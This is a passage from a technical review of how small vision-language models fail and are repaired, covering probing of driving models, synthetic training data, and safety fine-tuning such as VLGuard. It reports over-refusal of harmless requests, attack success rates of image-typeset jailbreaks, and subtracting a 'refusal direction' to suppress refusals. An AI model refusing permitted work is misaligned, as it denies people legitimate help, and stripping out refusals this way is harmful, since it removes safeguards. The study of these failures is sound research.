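*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas et al., 2026) divides wrong answers into two kinds. In a perceptual failure, the information needed to answer does not reach the model's last layer in a readable form. In a cognitive failure, it does, but the model still answers wrongly. The study tests six vision-language models with under four billion parameters each, small enough to run on a car's computer. Two are successive training stages of the same model, VST. The study measures accuracy on very simple traffic questions, so it does not address refusals and is only indirectly relevant to warnings.

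In a driving simulator, they made sets of images that were identical except for one element:

- whether a pedestrian or a traffic barrel was present, and how many there were
- which of a truck's blinkers was on
- which side of the road a pedestrian was walking on
- which way a pedestrian or a bicycle was heading

The distance to the object ranged from 5 to 50 metres. For every layer of each model, they trained linear probes, which for a question with two answers compute

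score = w · f + b

Here f is the layer's activations (the numbers it produces for an image) after rescaling, and w and b are learned weights. A score above zero means one answer, such as "left", and a score below zero means the other. The probes were tested on a simulated town that was not in the training images, so a high score on that test suggests that the layer represents the blinker and that the probe has not just memorised the scenery.

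The comparison at the last layer is the most informative, because the model computes its next word from the same vector that the probe uses. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at five metres, where guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Blinker: model's answer | Blinker: probe | Pedestrian's direction: model's answer | Pedestrian's direction: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 50.0 | 64.9 |
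| InternVL3.5 | 50.0 | 99.9 | 53.0 | 63.0 |
| Qwen3-VL | 100.0 | 99.9 | 45.0 | 60.5 |
| VST, supervised fine-tuning only | 58.0 | 98.1 | 50.0 | 62.6 |
| VST, with reinforcement learning | 81.0 | 99.7 | 50.0 | 66.7 |
| DriveFusionQA | 50.0 | 89.2 | 50.0 | 66.6 |

InternVL3.5 did no better than chance on the blinker, although the probe recovered the right answer from the model's last layer almost every time, so this is a clear cognitive failure. On the pedestrian's direction, all six models performed at chance and the probes did only slightly better, so Theodoridis and colleagues would class this failure as perceptual.

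A "perceptual" failure can arise in the image encoder or later in the model. At five metres, the encoders of Ovis2.5 and Qwen3-VL held some information about the pedestrian's direction in their middle layers, but later parts of the model lost it. In InternVL3.5, the connecting layer was a strong bottleneck for direction. At long range, the loss began in the encoder. A better encoder might therefore help with distant objects but do little to help the model identify a nearby pedestrian's direction.

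Distance can also turn one kind of failure into the other. The blinker information was easy to read at five metres, but at 20 metres and beyond, the encoders kept too little of it for the language model to recover. A report that omitted distance from its conditions would merge two failure modes that need different remedies.

A probe shows only that information is present, and the model may make no use of it. To check this, Theodoridis and colleagues pushed the activations along the probe's direction while the model described a picture:

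new activations = old activations + α × s

where s is the probe's direction, scaled to length one, and α is the strength of the push. A push from "person" towards "no person" should remove the person from the description and leave everything else alone. This worked in at least 94% of usable cases for the presence of a pedestrian, in every model. For InternVL3.5 and the blinker it worked in 26 of 31, so the information could influence what that model wrote even though its answers were at chance. In DriveFusionQA, which its developers had fine-tuned for driving, a push from one pedestrian to two worked in only 3 of 38 cases, although probes could read the number well. The success rule was generous, since a picture counted if any of five strengths had the intended effect.

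Some cognitive failures may arise at the last step, when the model chooses a word. When the right answer was "Two", fragments such as "tw" sometimes took probability away from it. A classifier that used a few such tokens recovered most of the lost accuracy in some cases, but little or none in others. Qwen3-VL answered every blinker question correctly when the prompt listed the possible answers, but scored 52% when the prompt left them out and the researchers compared the probabilities of "left" and "right" instead. A diagnosis of cognitive failure therefore applies to a model together with a prompt.

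Theodoridis and colleagues suggest better image encoders for perceptual failures and changes in training for cognitive ones, but they did not test any remedy. In their comparison of two versions of VST, the reinforcement learning stage raised the blinker score from 58% to 81%, while the probe's score hardly moved. This suggests that training can repair a cognitive failure without giving the model more visual information, but the evidence comes from one question in one model, with about 100 test images. The images were all simulated. Probes for the presence and number of pedestrians carried over fairly well to real photographs, but the study did not check the other probes.

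### When an instruction overrides what the model sees

A model may also withhold an answer it could have given, because its instructions make it too cautious. In *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026), Gupta and Chakraborty asked three VLMs the same harmless questions about the same images under two prompts. The first asked for a concise answer, and the second told the model to be "safe and cautious" and abstain unless the evidence was clearly visible. "Safety" here means the second instruction. The study did not vary the models' safety training or use harmful requests, so it measures a behavior related to over-refusal.

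Under the cautious prompt, Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal rate rose from zero to 32%, 28% and 56% on three sets of questions. Phi-3-Vision's rose from 4–7% to 36–44%, while LLaVA-v1.6's never exceeded 13%. Some of the refusals were plainly mistaken. When asked where a bus was, Qwen3-VL answered "On the street" under the first prompt but "Not visible" under the cautious one. Others were artefacts of the scoring. Gupta and Chakraborty counted any reply containing "not visible" as a refusal, even though it is a reasonable way to say no when asked whether an image contains a car.

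They then asked whether the model had stopped using the image. For each layer, they measured

visual influence = score of the first word with the original image − score of the same word with a heavily blurred image

The image still influenced the models' first word when they declined to answer. The paper concludes that the models still see the answer, but this test cannot establish that. When a model refuses, its first word begins the refusal, so the test shows that the image affects the refusal, not whether the model has the correct answer. In Qwen3-VL and LLaVA, the influence also weakened in the deeper layers when the models refused.

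Their intervention is better evidence. They averaged the model's activations separately for refused and answered questions, then subtracted the difference between the averages, a "refusal direction", while the model ran. On everyday questions from the VQA-v2 set, Qwen3-VL's refusals fell from 32% to 9%, its correct answers rose from 63% to 81% and its wrong answers rose from 5% to 10%. Most of the recovered answers were right, so in those cases the model evidently had the information. On POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, refusals fell from 56% to 1%, but correct answers rose by 27 points and wrong ones by 30, about what guessing would have produced. For Phi-3-Vision on the same questions, the intervention raised correct answers from 55% to 85% and slightly reduced wrong ones.

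The evidence that caution kept a model from giving an answer it could otherwise produce is thus strong for some combinations of model and question and weak for others. A repair team can start with a simple check, rerunning the failing cases without the cautious instruction. If the failures disappear, changing the prompt may fix the problem without retraining the model.

### A cause named by another model is a hypothesis

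Developers often let a second model propose the causes, as Gemini did in the robot study by Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal, and a method described in a later section trains a driving model on written diagnoses. But such a diagnosis comes from the same evidence as the original complaint, an image and a wrong answer. Nothing in InternVL3.5's wrong answers about the blinker and the pedestrian's direction shows that the information was present in one case and missing in the other, so a second model can only offer the explanation that sounds most likely.

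Asking the failing model to explain its error does not reliably identify the cause. Gangisetty and colleagues found that explanations for wrong answers often gave general safety advice or cited details that were not in the picture, such as a wet road. Whoever writes the report could easily mistake a fluent explanation of this kind for the cause.

An intervention can confirm a hypothesis about the cause if engineers predict the result beforehand. If the diagnosis is that the model overlooks pedestrians in dark clothing, engineers can lighten the clothing, leave the rest of the image unchanged, and see whether the warnings return. This also works on closed models, since four of the five tests require only sending inputs and reading answers. Interventions can mislead, because an edited image may contain other changes, and altering the activations may put the model into states that never occur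 in normal use. Even so, it is much harder for a diagnosis to pass these tests just by sounding plausible.

The cause of a failure sometimes matters little if the repair works, and an easy repair may be worth trying before a long investigation. But a repair that adds training examples changes several things at once, so engineers can't confirm the diagnosis if it works and won't know what to try next if it fails. The cause field should record who or what proposed the cause and which interventions support it, and "unknown" should be an acceptable entry.

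### The invented case, diagnosed

The driver-warning model failed in 66 of 240 cases with the image. Suppose engineers replace each image with a written description and the model now fails in 12 of 240 (5.0%, with an interval of 2.9% to 8.5%). That is close to its overall failure rate of 4%, so it has evidently learned that a half-hidden pedestrian calls for a warning. The engineers then show it the images again and ask it to say what each one shows. It names the pedestrian and the object in front correctly in 216 of 240 cases (90%).

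Together, these results suggest that the model mostly sees the pedestrian and does not use what it sees. The totals also show how far that claim can go. The model misnamed something in 24 cases. Even if all 24 were among the 66 failures, there would still be 42 failures (64%) in which it named everything correctly and gave no warning. By the same reasoning, the description must have put right at least 54 of the 66. The number of failures that meet both conditions is then at least

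42 + 54 − 66 = 30

and could be as high as 66. The engineers do not have to settle for this range, because they know which cases failed which test and can count the overlap directly.

The failure could still be perceptual. Naming a pedestrian and a parked van is easier than seeing that the person is about to step out from behind the van, and the models that Theodoridis and colleagues tested could usually tell that a pedestrian was present but not which way the person was walking. The descriptions may also have helped too much, if their writers mentioned the pedestrian first and left out the shop signs. Text might make the model more inclined to warn in general, which testing it on descriptions of empty night streets would reveal. If the model does recognise the danger, the results do not show whether it fails to use that information because of the system prompt, the choice of words or a weak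 link between what it recognises and what it advises.

The engineers could settle much of this by adding the model's own list of objects, written before it received the driver's question, to the prompt alongside the image. Because this adds no outside information, if the warnings return, the model had the information it needed and the failure is cognitive. If they do not, the list probably lacks something that the human descriptions contained, such as where the pedestrian was heading. Until someone has run that test, the entry under "probable cause" should read: "The model usually recognises the pedestrian but does not turn this into a warning. The description and naming tests support this, but no intervention on the images or the prompt has yet confirmed it."

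## Repair with generated training data aimed at a failure mode

Engineers can use a failure report as a specification for new training data. The conditions in the report determine what the new examples must show, and the probable cause suggests which part of them has to be new. If the invented driver-warning model could not detect pedestrians at night, it would need more night images. If it detects them but gives no warning, as its tests suggested, new questions and answers about images already in its training data may be enough.

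The work takes five steps:

1. Find or make cases that meet the conditions. Engineers can search a large image collection for half-hidden pedestrians at night, edit daytime photographs into night scenes, or generate pictures from a description.
2. Label them. An edited picture can keep its old label if the edit leaves the right answer unchanged. Found and generated pictures need a label from a person or another model.
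3. Filter out pictures that miss the conditions or no longer fit their label, such as a street so dark that the pedestrian has vanished.
4. Mix the rest with ordinary training data, so that the model keeps its other skills.
5. Retrain the model and test it on images that had no role in the earlier steps.

Searching yields real photographs, but they may look different from the model's training images, and a condition that is rare in one collection is often rare in others. Editing avoids both problems. It also lets engineers easily keep the model from learning a shortcut. If they darkened only streets with a pedestrian, the model could learn to warn whenever it is dark. Darkening empty streets too, while keeping their "no warning" label, prevents this.

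Three recent studies followed versions of this procedure. All of them measured accuracy, and none tested refusals or harmful requests.

### Editing one attribute and keeping the label

*SafeFix* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repaired image classifiers, which pick one label from a fixed list and are much simpler than VLMs. In one task, classifiers trained on 80,000 photographs of celebrity faces from CelebA decided whether a person was wearing lipstick. In the other, classifiers trained on 10,400 pictures of everyday objects sorted such pictures into ten classes. The study used the networks ResNet-18, ViT-B/16 and CLIP.

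SafeFix first looks for rare slices where the model is inaccurate. GPT-4 proposes attributes such as hair colour, and BLIP, a small VLM, records their values for every image. SafeFix then applies the slice rule, with a margin of one percentage point, only to values found in under 5% of the validation images, which are kept out of training. In the lipstick task, the most frequent problems for ResNet were red hair, brown skin and a sad expression.

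To make a new example, SafeFix reduces a training photograph to a soft outline. An image generator then redraws the picture within that outline, changing the hair colour, skin colour and expression. The new face keeps the old lipstick label. A VLM, usually Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answers a yes-or-no question about each changed attribute and another about the label, and SafeFix keeps the picture only if every answer is yes. About 70% of the faces passed. In one failed edit, the generator turned the background red and left the hair unchanged. The filter's answers are uncertain for some attributes, such as expression. Qwen2.5-VL accepted about 80% of the edited expressions as sad, while LLaVA-1.5-7B accepted over 95%.

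Xu, Zhang and colleagues then retrained each classifier on the original photographs plus the accepted pictures. With 1,000 new faces, accuracy rose from 90.68% to 91.69% for ResNet, from 85.07% to 87.65% for ViT and from 89.85% to 90.72% for CLIP. Adding 10,000 faces instead gave almost the same accuracy for ResNet and slightly lower accuracy for ViT and CLIP.

The main baseline was HiBug, an earlier method that writes the attributes with the most errors into a prompt and generates pictures from it. It uses no starting photograph and no filter. Its 1,000 faces raised accuracy by only 0.25 points for ResNet and 0.18 for CLIP, but by 2.53 for ViT, almost as much as SafeFix.

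The gains on individual slices are larger. In the object task, Xu, Zhang and colleagues added 100 pictures edited to show pink objects and fabric textures. ResNet's accuracy rose from 69.90% to 74.76% on pink objects and from 65.85% to 75.61% on fabric ones. Its accuracy on pictures with a rocky background, which the repair had not targeted, stayed the same. They conclude that the gains are concentrated on the targeted slices.

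The counts behind these percentages weaken that conclusion. The fabric accuracies match 27 correct answers out of 41 images before the repair and 31 after it (or the same shares of 82 or 123 images, the only other sizes the 5% limit allows). With 41 images, the 95% interval for the original accuracy runs from about 51% to 78%, which includes the accuracy after the repair. Overall accuracy rose from 71.81% to 74.08%, or by 59 correct answers on 2,600 validation images. The two targeted slices can account for at most about 17 of these, so most of the improvement was on other images. Since the new images enlarged the training set by only 1%, part of the improvement may be ordinary variation between training runs.

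SafeFix also reduced the number of flagged slices, and it worked better when it repaired several attributes at once. In the lipstick task, ResNet had 10 flagged slices before the repair, 7 after training on faces with only the expression changed, and 4 after training on faces with all three attributes changed. In the object task, the number fell from 13 to 10 when the repair targeted fabric alone, to 9 with pink alone, and to 7 with both.

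These counts are sensitive to chance, because a slice needs to be only one point below average to be flagged. The validation set contains 621 red-haired faces, and accuracy measured on that many images can be off by about plus or minus 2.4 points. After repair with 10,000 new faces, the ResNet got only about eight more of the 621 right. Its accuracy on them before the repair was 90.02%, which is 0.66 points below average and too close to be flagged. Elsewhere, the paper gives the accuracy for red hair as 89.01%, which is low enough to be flagged.

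The study also measured the repair on the same validation images it had used to select slices with low accuracy. A slice that did badly partly by chance will tend to do better after any retraining. Testing on new images would have removed this effect, and retraining the classifier without the edited pictures would have shown how large it was.

### Letting disagreement between models choose the examples

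SafeFix can repair only attributes that appear on its list. *Differences That Matter* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2025), from Google and Johns Hopkins University, describes AuditDM, a system that doesn't use a list. AuditDM trains a VLM called the auditor to produce cases that a target model gets wrong, much as Jain and colleagues trained their questioner. Given an image, the auditor, a copy of Gemma3-4B, can write a new question about it, a caption from which an image generator draws a new picture, or a command for an image editor. In one example, the command replaced the banana slices on a piece of toast with blueberries. PaliGemma2-28B still called it banana toast, but the much smaller PaliGemma2-3B did not.

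The target and a group of reference models then answer the same question about the same image. The auditor learns by GRPO with the reward

reward = 1 if the target's answer differs in meaning from the reference answer, and 0 otherwise

No person supplies a correct answer, so the method assumes that a question probably makes sense and has an answer if the reference models agree on one. It also assumes that the target is rarely right when all the reference models are wrong. If both assumptions hold, the reference models' shared answer can serve as the training label.

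To check the assumptions, Liu and colleagues examined 1,000 disagreements by hand. The target was wrong in 81.3%, both answers were acceptable in 11.5%, and the question could not be answered from the image in 7.2%. The supplement to the later version of *Differences That Matter*, for the 2026 CVPR conference on computer vision, also includes errors shared by the target and the reference models in the 7.2%, and treats the other 92.8% as correctly labelled.

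Training made the auditor much better at finding errors. In 20,000 attempts against PaliGemma2-3B, 91.1% of its cases exposed an error, compared with 21.4% for the untrained auditor when prompted for difficult cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 supplied the correct answers for this test, and people checked the cases where the two disagreed. The 91.1% probably includes some ambiguous questions, since it exceeds the share of genuine errors in the hand-checked sample.

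Gemma3 also sorts the errors into categories of weakness. PaliGemma2-28B, for example, did worse than the 3B model at counting, naming colours and avoiding hallucination (describing things that are not in the picture). Liu and colleagues' conference slides show a short written report of such weaknesses next to an offer of about 1.1 million training examples. But the auditor produces the examples by looking for disagreement, regardless of category, so the report summarises the errors and does not guide the repair.

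For the first set of repairs, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned PaliGemma2-3B separately on eight tasks, adding one new example for every original one. On AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams, the model's score rose from 76.0 to 85.3, slightly above the 84.6 of the 28B model trained on the original data alone. On questions about charts, the score rose from 54.0 to 63.8. The smallest gain, 1.5 points, was on RefCOCO, where the model must locate an object from a description.

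One repair of Gemma3-4B used no labelled data. The auditor wrote questions for 1.3 million images, the model trained on them, and a new auditor then looked for the remaining errors. After two rounds, scores rose on all eight general benchmarks. The size of the gain on one of them, MMBench, is unclear because the paper's introduction gives a rise from 67.6 to 73.8, while its results table gives 75.0. The 73.8 is probably a copying error, since the 2026 supplement also gives 75.0 and 73.8 is the score of the larger Gemma3-12B.

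The score on POPE, which tests for hallucinated objects, rose only from 85.1 to 85.5. POPE is the benchmark closest to a safety concern, since a model that hallucinates objects may also hallucinate hazards. The test may leave little room for improvement, as Gemma3-12B scored 86.0 and Gemma3-27B 85.2.

Some of the generated data made the model worse. Liu and colleagues trained PaliGemma2-3B, at a lower image resolution, on one kind of new example at a time. In the table, "worse" means that the score fell as they added more examples of that kind.

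| Training data | GQA (everyday photographs) | RefCOCO (locating objects) | AI2D (diagrams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data only | 66.2 | 73.4 | 74.7 |
| With new questions | 68.5 | worse | 78.2 |
| With newly generated images | 66.9 | worse | worse |
| With edited images | 67.2 | 74.6 | 76.3 |
| Best combination | 69.8 | 74.6 | 79.4 |

Training on newly generated images worsened performance on diagrams, probably because the generator cannot draw them accurately, and on locating objects, where the reference models could not provide reliable positions. Edited images improved performance on all three tasks. For locating objects, Liu and colleagues kept only edits that left the object in place, so the original label still applied. New questions about the original images produced the largest gains on two of the tasks. This fits the idea that a model can often improve without new images, which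 would help in repairing the driver-warning model.

### Building new examples from explained errors

In *Learning from Reasoning Failures via Synthetic Data Generation*, Ben Melech Stan, Aflalo and colleagues (2026) added a step in which a model diagnoses each error in writing before generating new examples. They ran LLaVA-1.5-7B and GPT-4o on the training questions of four benchmarks and kept those that LLaVA got wrong and GPT-4o got right. GPT-4o then received the image, the question, the correct answer and LLaVA's answer, proposed reasons for the error, and wrote new examples that required the same kind of reasoning. In one case, LLaVA answered "pink" when asked for the colours of a pink, green and white sweater. GPT-4o attributed this to a focus on the dominant colour and wrote new questions about patterned outfits and abstract paintings.

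For infographics and science questions, where image generators tend to get the text and layout wrong, GPT-4o wrote ten new questions about the original picture. For OK-VQA, a set of questions that require outside knowledge, it described ten new pictures per error, and an image generator drew ten versions of each. VizWiz, a set of photographs taken by blind people, got both kinds of new examples. GPT-4o then rated every example from 1 to 3, and only those rated 3 were kept. This removed 81% of the VizWiz examples with generated images but only 5% of the new questions about infographics. The final set has 553,992 examples, 58% of them with generated images.

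Three of the researchers scored 200 examples and gave the answers an average of 2.78 out of 3. Five raters gave the diagnoses an average of 2.81. The ratings show only that the diagnoses were plausible, although Ben Melech Stan and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o usually identified the true cause.

The effect of the new examples depended heavily on how the researchers added them to training. When they mixed about 125,000 new examples into the 625,000 image examples of LLaVA's usual training, the model's accuracy on OK-VQA rose from 57.0% to 61.1%. When they instead continued training the finished model on the new examples alone, its OK-VQA accuracy fell from 57.1% to 45.8%, although its accuracy on the infographics and science questions rose. Testing this second model only on infographics would not have revealed the drop.

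Ben Melech Stan and colleagues also tried to repair a single kind of failure. They grouped GPT-4o's explanations by similarity into eight clusters. Some were specific, such as errors in reading text (9.2% of the explanations), and others were vague, such as "weakness in visual analysis" (18.6%). They then added 10,579 examples aimed at failures to recognise objects to the training data and tested LLaVA on six image-classification sets, with the classes as multiple-choice options.

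Accuracy rose from 39.6% to 96.4% on a two-way pet test and from 20.6% to 52.0% on iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal species. It rose by five points on handwritten digits and hardly changed on clothing, food or CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of common objects. The jump on pets is probably not a gain in recognition, because guessing between two options would give 50%, and a model that scores 39.6% is more likely to have trouble with the form of the question. The new examples may have taught LLaVA how to answer such questions, which would also explain why the effect varied so much between sets.

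### How much of the gain comes from targeting

All of these repairs add data, and more data can help regardless of its content. A fair test of targeting therefore compares targeted data with an equal amount of other data. Each of the three studies includes a comparison of this kind. The table gives the change in score, in points, relative to the same model with no added data.

| Study and test | Added data | Aimed at failures | Other data |
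|---|---|---|---|
| Xu, Zhang and colleagues: lipstick, ResNet | 1,000 images | +1.01 | +0.19 (generic prompts) |
| Lipstick, ViT | 1,000 images | +2.58 | +0.58 (generic prompts) |
| Lipstick, CLIP | 1,000 images | +0.87 | +0.01 (generic prompts) |
| Liu and colleagues: Gemma3-4B, average of seven benchmarks | Questions on the same image pool | +5.6 | +0.9 (no trained auditor) |
| Ben Melech Stan and colleagues: LLaVA, infographics | 10,074 examples | +4.1 | +4.9 (real data) |
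| LLaVA, science questions | 5,585 examples | +1.1 | −0.7 (real data) |
| LLaVA, OK-VQA | 9,009 examples | +4.3 | −2.7 (real data) |
| LLaVA, OK-VQA | About 125,000 examples | +4.1 | +0.7 and −7.6 (two other synthetic sets) |

The amount of data alone clearly explains little of the improvement. Outside the infographics, the other data added less than a point or did harm. Adding more targeted data also tended to bring smaller gains. AuditDM achieved 3.7 points of its 5.6-point gain on Gemma3-4B with a fifth of its examples. On OK-VQA, LLaVA reached 61.3% with 9,009 targeted examples that GPT-4o had built from 607 of LLaVA's errors, and 61.5% with nearly 14 times as many. Infographics were an exception, as accuracy kept rising, from 30.8% with about 10,000 targeted examples to 34.3% with 86,000.

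Targeting does not necessarily explain the rest, because the two kinds of data also differ in other ways. The generic pictures in the lipstick task came from a prompt that named only the class, with no photograph to edit and no filter. HiBug's targeted prompts also lack the editing and the filter, so comparing them with the generic prompts better isolates the effect of targeting. For ResNet, targeted prompts raised accuracy by 0.25 points and generic prompts by 0.19, so nearly all of SafeFix's advantage there came from better pictures. For ViT, targeted prompts did far better with 1,000 images (2.53 against 0.58 points) but about the same with 10,000 (0.94 against 0.85). Mask-ControlNet, a method that generates partly covered faces and uses no diagnosis, raised ViT's accuracy by 2.81 points with 10,000 images, compared with 2.01 for SafeFix.

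In the AuditDM comparison, the other training data were questions that an ordinary Gemma3-4B wrote about the same images where no question existed. The paper does not specify who answered them. The auditor's questions had answers that several reference models, some from other families, agreed on. If the ordinary questions had worse answers, part of the 4.8-point difference came from training on better answers. The repaired model's score on AI2D rose from 76.0 to 85.3, but it trained on twice as many examples as the original, and there is no comparison using equal amounts of data.

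Real data make a stricter comparison, because they come from the same benchmark as the test. On infographics, they did slightly better than the targeted examples. On the other two benchmarks, they left LLaVA worse than before, so the targeted examples beat only a weak baseline there. Ben Melech Stan and colleagues saw a similar result when they continued LLaVA's training on OK-VQA alone, and they suspect overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples so closely that it does poorly on new ones. The other synthetic sets make a more lenient comparison, because their makers did not build them from these benchmarks. GPT-4o's examples therefore had an advantage in subject matter and question style even before any targeting.

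The same examples also helped models whose errors nobody had analysed. Continued training on 124,000 of them raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on the science questions from 67.9% to 85.5%, while LLaVA, whose errors they were meant to correct, rose only from 70.8% to 73.2%. Ben Melech Stan and colleagues present this as a sign that the data is useful more widely, but it is also a reason to doubt that the gains came from matching the examples to one model's errors. More likely, much of the benefit comes from well-made practice on the test's subject and format.

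The most direct evidence for targeting failure modes is a small experiment with CLIP in the SafeFix study. Yellow hair and red hair were both rare in the lipstick data, but CLIP did badly only on yellow hair. Xu, Zhang and colleagues used the same method to make edited faces for each colour. Adding the yellow-haired faces raised accuracy on their slice by 5.14 points, while adding the red-haired faces lowered accuracy on theirs by 0.81 points. This suggests that an engineer should not add pictures of an attribute just because it is rare.

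Even so, the contrast is less sharp than it appears from the two numbers. A fall of 0.81 points is about five of the 621 red-haired faces. The yellow slice qualified because it scored low on the same validation images, so some of its rise could have come with any retraining. Training on red-haired faces also produced comparable gains on some other attributes and on overall accuracy. Choosing the right attribute may have determined which slice improved most but made little difference to the overall improvement.

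For a safety repair, improvement on the targeted slice can matter more than average improvement. A team that wants fewer missed pedestrians at night gains little from a model that is one point better on average. On present evidence, it can expect carefully made and filtered examples to do better than the same number of generic ones. How much the diagnosis itself adds remains uncertain, because none of the three studies changed only the errors that the examples came from while holding the source of the images, the labels and the filter constant. A team can make that comparison on its own model by training a second copy on the same number of examples, built in the same way from cases that the model had answered correctly, and comparing the two copies on new images of the slice.

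## Training models to handle harmful requests without learning shortcuts

The repairs in the previous section aimed at accuracy. Models can also be trained to refuse harmful requests, but they may learn to recognize these requests by superficial cues, such as a turn of phrase or the presence of any picture. A model that relies on such cues will still pass the test if the test set has the same regularities as the training data.

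### The usual objective and its weight

Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Mirage*, write the usual objective for safety fine-tuning as

total loss = loss on unsafe examples + γ × loss on ordinary examples

The unsafe examples are harmful requests with a safe reference answer, often a refusal. The ordinary examples are harmless requests with helpful answers, and γ ≥ 0 weights their loss. If γ is zero, a model could reach a low loss by refusing everything. If γ is very large, the model stays helpful but learns little about refusing harmful requests.

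Engineers often set the weight γ through the mix of data. If they pool all the examples and average the loss, γ is roughly the number of ordinary examples divided by the number of unsafe ones. In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on about 2,000 unsafe and 1,000 harmless examples, so γ was about 0.5. On XSTest, a text-only set, the model then answered none of the harmful questions, down from 26.5%. But the share it answered of harmless questions that sound harmful, such as how to kill a Python process, also fell, from 91.2% to 41.6%. With 5,000 more ordinary examples (γ of about 3), it answered 6.0% of the harmful questions and 80.8% of the harmless ones.

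Changing the weight γ cannot remove a shortcut on its own. Suppose a phrase appears in every unsafe example and in no ordinary one. A model that refuses whenever the phrase appears has a low loss on both sets, so no value of γ discourages this shortcut. Discouraging it requires different examples or a different loss.

### VLGuard and what later work found

Zong and colleagues describe their dataset, VLGuard, as the first public safety training set for VLMs. It has 977 harmful images, such as hateful memes, and 1,023 harmless ones. GPT-4V wrote one request for each harmful image, with an answer that explains the harm. For each harmless image, it wrote a harmless request and a harmful one.

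Safety fine-tuning looked very effective in 2024. Before it, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 87.5% of harmful requests about harmless images and 72.6% of requests about harmful images. Fine-tuning reduced these rates to 0.9% and 0.2%. It took less than an hour on two processors, and the training data included 5,000 ordinary examples. The success rate of attacks that typeset harmful instructions as images fell from 90.4% to zero, whereas training on a text-only safety set lowered it only to 87.0%. The main score counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as harmful, which favours a model trained on stock refusals. However, human raters also preferred the fine-tuned model's answers for more than 90% of the harmful requests they compared.

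Ding and colleagues later found that VLGuard training caused the refusals mentioned earlier, in which InternVL2.5-8B refused 42.5% of harmless requests with harmless pictures. The model refused 48.7% when a blank white square replaced the picture and 38.0% when there was no picture. The blank square made more difference to Qwen2-VL-7B, which refused 42.2% with it and 17.6% with text alone. A white square contains nothing harmful, so the presence of an image had become a partial reason to refuse. Qwen2-VL's accuracy on a benchmark of questions about several images also fell, from 62.9% to 45.8%. Most of the failed responses that Ding and colleagues examined began with "I'm sorry".

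To test whether the reference answers were the cause, the researchers kept VLGuard's images and requests but had a larger model replace each refusal with a short explanation of the danger and a safe response. Qwen2-VL trained on this version scored 61.8% on the same benchmark, so the stock refusals had caused most of the damage.

### Several images and written reasoning

Even with better answers, VLGuard did little to help models handle requests like the one for running tips at the cliff edge. Ding and colleagues attribute this to a lack of safety-related visual reasoning, meaning that models do not work out what the picture implies for the request. Their remedy, the Multi-Image Safety dataset, uses requests whose danger depends on how two pictures relate. For instance, pictures of a camera and a bedroom can together imply secret filming.

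A language model wrote harmful requests involving two objects and replaced the objects' names with phrases such as "the object in the first image". An image generator drew the objects, and human reviewers and GPT-4o removed cases that were meaningless or posed no risk. About 4,000 requests whose text still sounded dangerous became the training set, and those with neutral text became the tests. The tests include 1,675 easy cases, in which the pictures contain something openly harmful, and 510 hard cases, in which they do not.

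InternVL2.5-78B generated the training set's reference answers, which identify what is in both pictures, reason about the risk and then respond safely. Ding and colleagues added only 500 general questions, so γ is about one eighth.

After this training, InternVL2.5-8B's attack success rate fell from 80.12% to 0.24% on the easy cases and from 84.51% to 0.20% (one harmful answer in 510) on the hard ones. On 100 cases with real photographs, it fell from 76% to zero. Nearly all the safe answers named the objects and explained the danger. Because the training and test cases came from the same process, results on other tests are more informative. On the test set from *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output*, which uses single images, InternVL2.5-8B's share of safe answers rose from 24.9% to 71.3%. The same training raised MiniCPM-V 2.6's share from 18.0% to 38.3%, less than the 49.7% it reached with the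 rewritten VLGuard.

Average accuracy on five general benchmarks rose from 60.47% to 61.30%. The safety examples probably didn't cause the gain, because without the 500 general questions the average was 60.53%, almost the same as before training. Two-thirds of the gain came from one benchmark, MuirBench, which tests understanding of several images, and adding the same 500 questions to two other safety datasets raised the MuirBench score by about six points in each case. The safety examples seem to have left general accuracy unchanged, which is still a much better result than training on VLGuard's original answers produced.

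Two variants of the training set separate the effect of the pictures from that of the reasoning. In the first, the model trained only on text that named the objects. Its attack success rate on the hard cases was 40.39%, so the pictures mattered. In the second, GPT-4o rewrote the answers to begin with an apology, and the rate fell to zero. A low attack success rate therefore does not show that a model has learned to reason about the danger.

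Zhou and colleagues' benchmark is a better test because it pairs the same kind of request with both safe and unsafe scenes. The table derives from Ding and colleagues' accuracy figures for InternVL2.5-8B. The gap shows how much the model's caution depends on the picture.

| Training data | Unsafe scenes treated as unsafe (%) | Safe scenes treated as unsafe (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
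| VLGuard, original answers | 60.3 | 36.7 | 23.7 |
| VLGuard, reasoned answers | 35.4 | 11.7 | 23.8 |
| Multi-Image Safety, text only | 14.7 | 1.0 | 13.7 |
| Multi-Image Safety, apology first | 72.7 | 56.3 | 16.3 |
| Multi-Image Safety, complete | 40.0 | 12.3 | 27.7 |

The model objected far more often to the unsafe scenes than to the safe ones, which suggests that VLGuard's 60.3% partly reflects an ability to recognise harmful intent, although Ding and colleagues argue that it does not. The complete Multi-Image Safety data widened this gap by only four points, which could be chance with about 300 scenes of each kind. For this model, reasoned answers mainly reduced how often it objected and did little to help it tell the scenes apart. In MiMo-VL-7B-RL, a model already trained to reason, they reduced objections and also helped it tell the scenes apart, with a gap of 26 points for VLGuard's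 reasoned answers and 9 for the original ones.

On MOSSBench, the set of harmless requests that look alarming, Ding and colleagues' method raised InternVL2.5-8B's over-refusal rate from 5.67% to 20.33%. This contradicts their claim that the method eliminates the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, although VLGuard training raised the rate much further, to 87.33%. Part of the decline on safe scenes arose because the scoring again penalised useful advice that included a safety reminder. Another likely reason is that the training set has no harmless counterparts to its harmful picture pairs, only unrelated general questions.

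### When refusal depends on wording

A model can pass a safety test and still rely on a shortcut in the text. Chen and colleagues examined the requests in VLGuard and found features of the wording that were unrelated to harm but occurred almost only in harmful requests, and others that occurred mostly in harmless ones. LLaVA-1.5 models fine-tuned on VLGuard learned to link these features with refusing or answering.

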